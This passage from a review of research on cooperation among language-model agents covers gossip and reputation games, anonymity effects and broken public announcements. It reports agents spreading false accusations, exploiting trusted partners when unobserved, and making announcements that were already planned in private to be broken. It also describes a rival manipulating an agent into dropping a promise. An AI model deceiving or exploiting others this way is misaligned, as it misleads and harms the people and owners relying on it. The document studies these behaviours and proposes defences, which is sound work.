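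One experiment tested dishonest gossip by including two agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than this pair, because they checked the messages against their own experience and stopped helping the two liars. That is encouraging, but two liars among a handful of agents who can't change their names are a much smaller threat than thousands of Sybil identities. Recipients also commented on every donation, whereas most agents in today's registries have no feedback.

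Results were less consistent in a version where five agents met in pairs and both sides chose simultaneously. With gossip, DeepSeek's reasoning mode again cooperated every time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated 23% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 17%.

### How models treat partners of high standing

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, studied the narrower question of whether models respond to a stranger's score. They tested five small open models in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt gave the partner's public score, from −5 to +5, and a short history that matched it. In half of the 1,000 trials, the prompt said that the model's own choice would go on its public record, and in the other half that it was anonymous.

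Three reasoning models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with partners who scored at least 3 than with partners who scored −3 or lower. For two models trained mainly to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, the difference was 37 points. Telling a model that its choice would be public raised cooperation by 12 points among the reasoning models and 4 points among the other two.

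When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with the top score of 5 than against one with a score of 4. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit very trustworthy partners when nobody will find out.

SODE assigned the reputation scores itself and ran no later rounds, so it shows that models respond to reputation but doesn't show that reputation can keep a population honest. The result is consistent with CoopEval, where models treated recent defectors much worse than other partners. It remains unclear whether models treat a partner with a good record better than a newcomer. SODE can't settle this because its comparison with partners of unknown standing rests on only ten control trials.

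### Why the studies disagree about reputation

The gossip experiments and CoopEval differ in several ways that could explain the gap:

- Payoffs: helping a partner is worth five times its cost in the gossip experiments, but only twice its cost in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. A lost reputation therefore hurts more in the gossip experiments.
- Horizon: with an 80% chance of continuing, a game lasts five rounds on average. The gossip prompt describes an endless game in which the future counts almost as much as the present.
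- Judgments: CoopEval gives agents raw histories and leaves each to form its own opinion. Gossip gives everyone the same verdict, with words that explain it.
- Models: CoopEval mixes six different models, while the gossip results come from groups that run on a single model, whose members probably judge each other in similar ways.

The effect of shared judgments has the most direct support. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0 without saying what the numbers meant, cooperation fell sharply. Explaining that 1 was positive and 0 negative helped, but several models still did worse than with full messages. This fits the theory of indirect reciprocity, which also predicts that shared judgments work better than private ones. Tewolde and colleagues left to future work any reputation system with a built-in rule for good and bad behaviour. Such a system might narrow the gap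 with contracts considerably.

The horizon is a less certain explanation. Zhu and colleagues found that models, especially reasoning models, generally cooperated more when the future counted for more. In CoopEval, models cooperated less when the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. These findings can't both hold for language models in general, and the CoopEval result comes from only a few runs of one game.

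Prompts can also change behaviour without changing the incentives. The gossip prompt asks agents to judge whether a partner is trustworthy and to avoid exploitation. Jung and colleagues added one sentence to a repeated game, reminding models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total score. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. It didn't help Llama 3.1 8B. Jung and colleagues didn't try the reminder in the reputation test, but the result suggests that some models defect because they consider only the current round. An owner could fix that by adding a line to the agent's instructions.

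### Promises that agents can break

Agents in a real market can also make promises that nobody enforces. In an earlier experiment, Shi and colleagues assigned promises to the models and argued that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own. The same group later studied how models follow up on their announcements over time.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, a model made a private plan, announced a move in public and then acted. In the settings with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already planned in private, so few resulted from a later change of plan. Honesty also depended on the game, as the same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all of them in another.

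Some models also treated an announcement as binding, while others treated it as talk with no consequences. The resulting differences in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Two honest owners could run into this problem if their agents use different models. A written contract can prevent it by stating whether a message creates an obligation and what happens after a breach.

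In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents running GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 would pay to repair the damage after a breach. Each game paired two copies of the same model and began with an outcome the experimenters chose, such as one agent having cheated the other. Both agents could then apologise and, in one version, offer compensation before choosing their next move.

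After one agent had cheated and paid compensation with its apology, GPT-5.5 and Gemini went on to mutual cooperation, but Claude and Mistral did not. Apologies without compensation were an even less reliable sign of later cooperation. Claude apologised after rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Mistral apologised after being cheated, then defected even when its opponent cooperated.

This is close to a paid commitment, except that the payment was voluntary and nobody had agreed on it before the breach. In the standard version of the apology game, cheating a cooperator reduced an agent's penalty from 2 to 0 and raised the victim's from 2 to 10. A payment of just over 2 would have cancelled the cheat's gain, but restoring the victim's position would have taken 8. Ufeoshi and colleagues ended each game after the next move, so they didn't test whether paying made agents more honest over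 a longer relationship.

Agents can also fail to keep a promise without meaning to cheat. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things they have no means of doing. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) examines what happens when other people in a simulated workplace chat tell an agent to drop a promise. Larger models and those that reason step by step dropped it when anyone directly told them to. Smaller models kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it.

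In a market, a rival could exploit the first fault by telling a seller's agent that the buyer had cancelled the order. The study found that agents could correct this fault if they had a rule about who may release them from a promise and each kept a ledger of what it had promised to whom. The ledger would also help an agent that restarts halfway through a job and has no other memory of the agreement.
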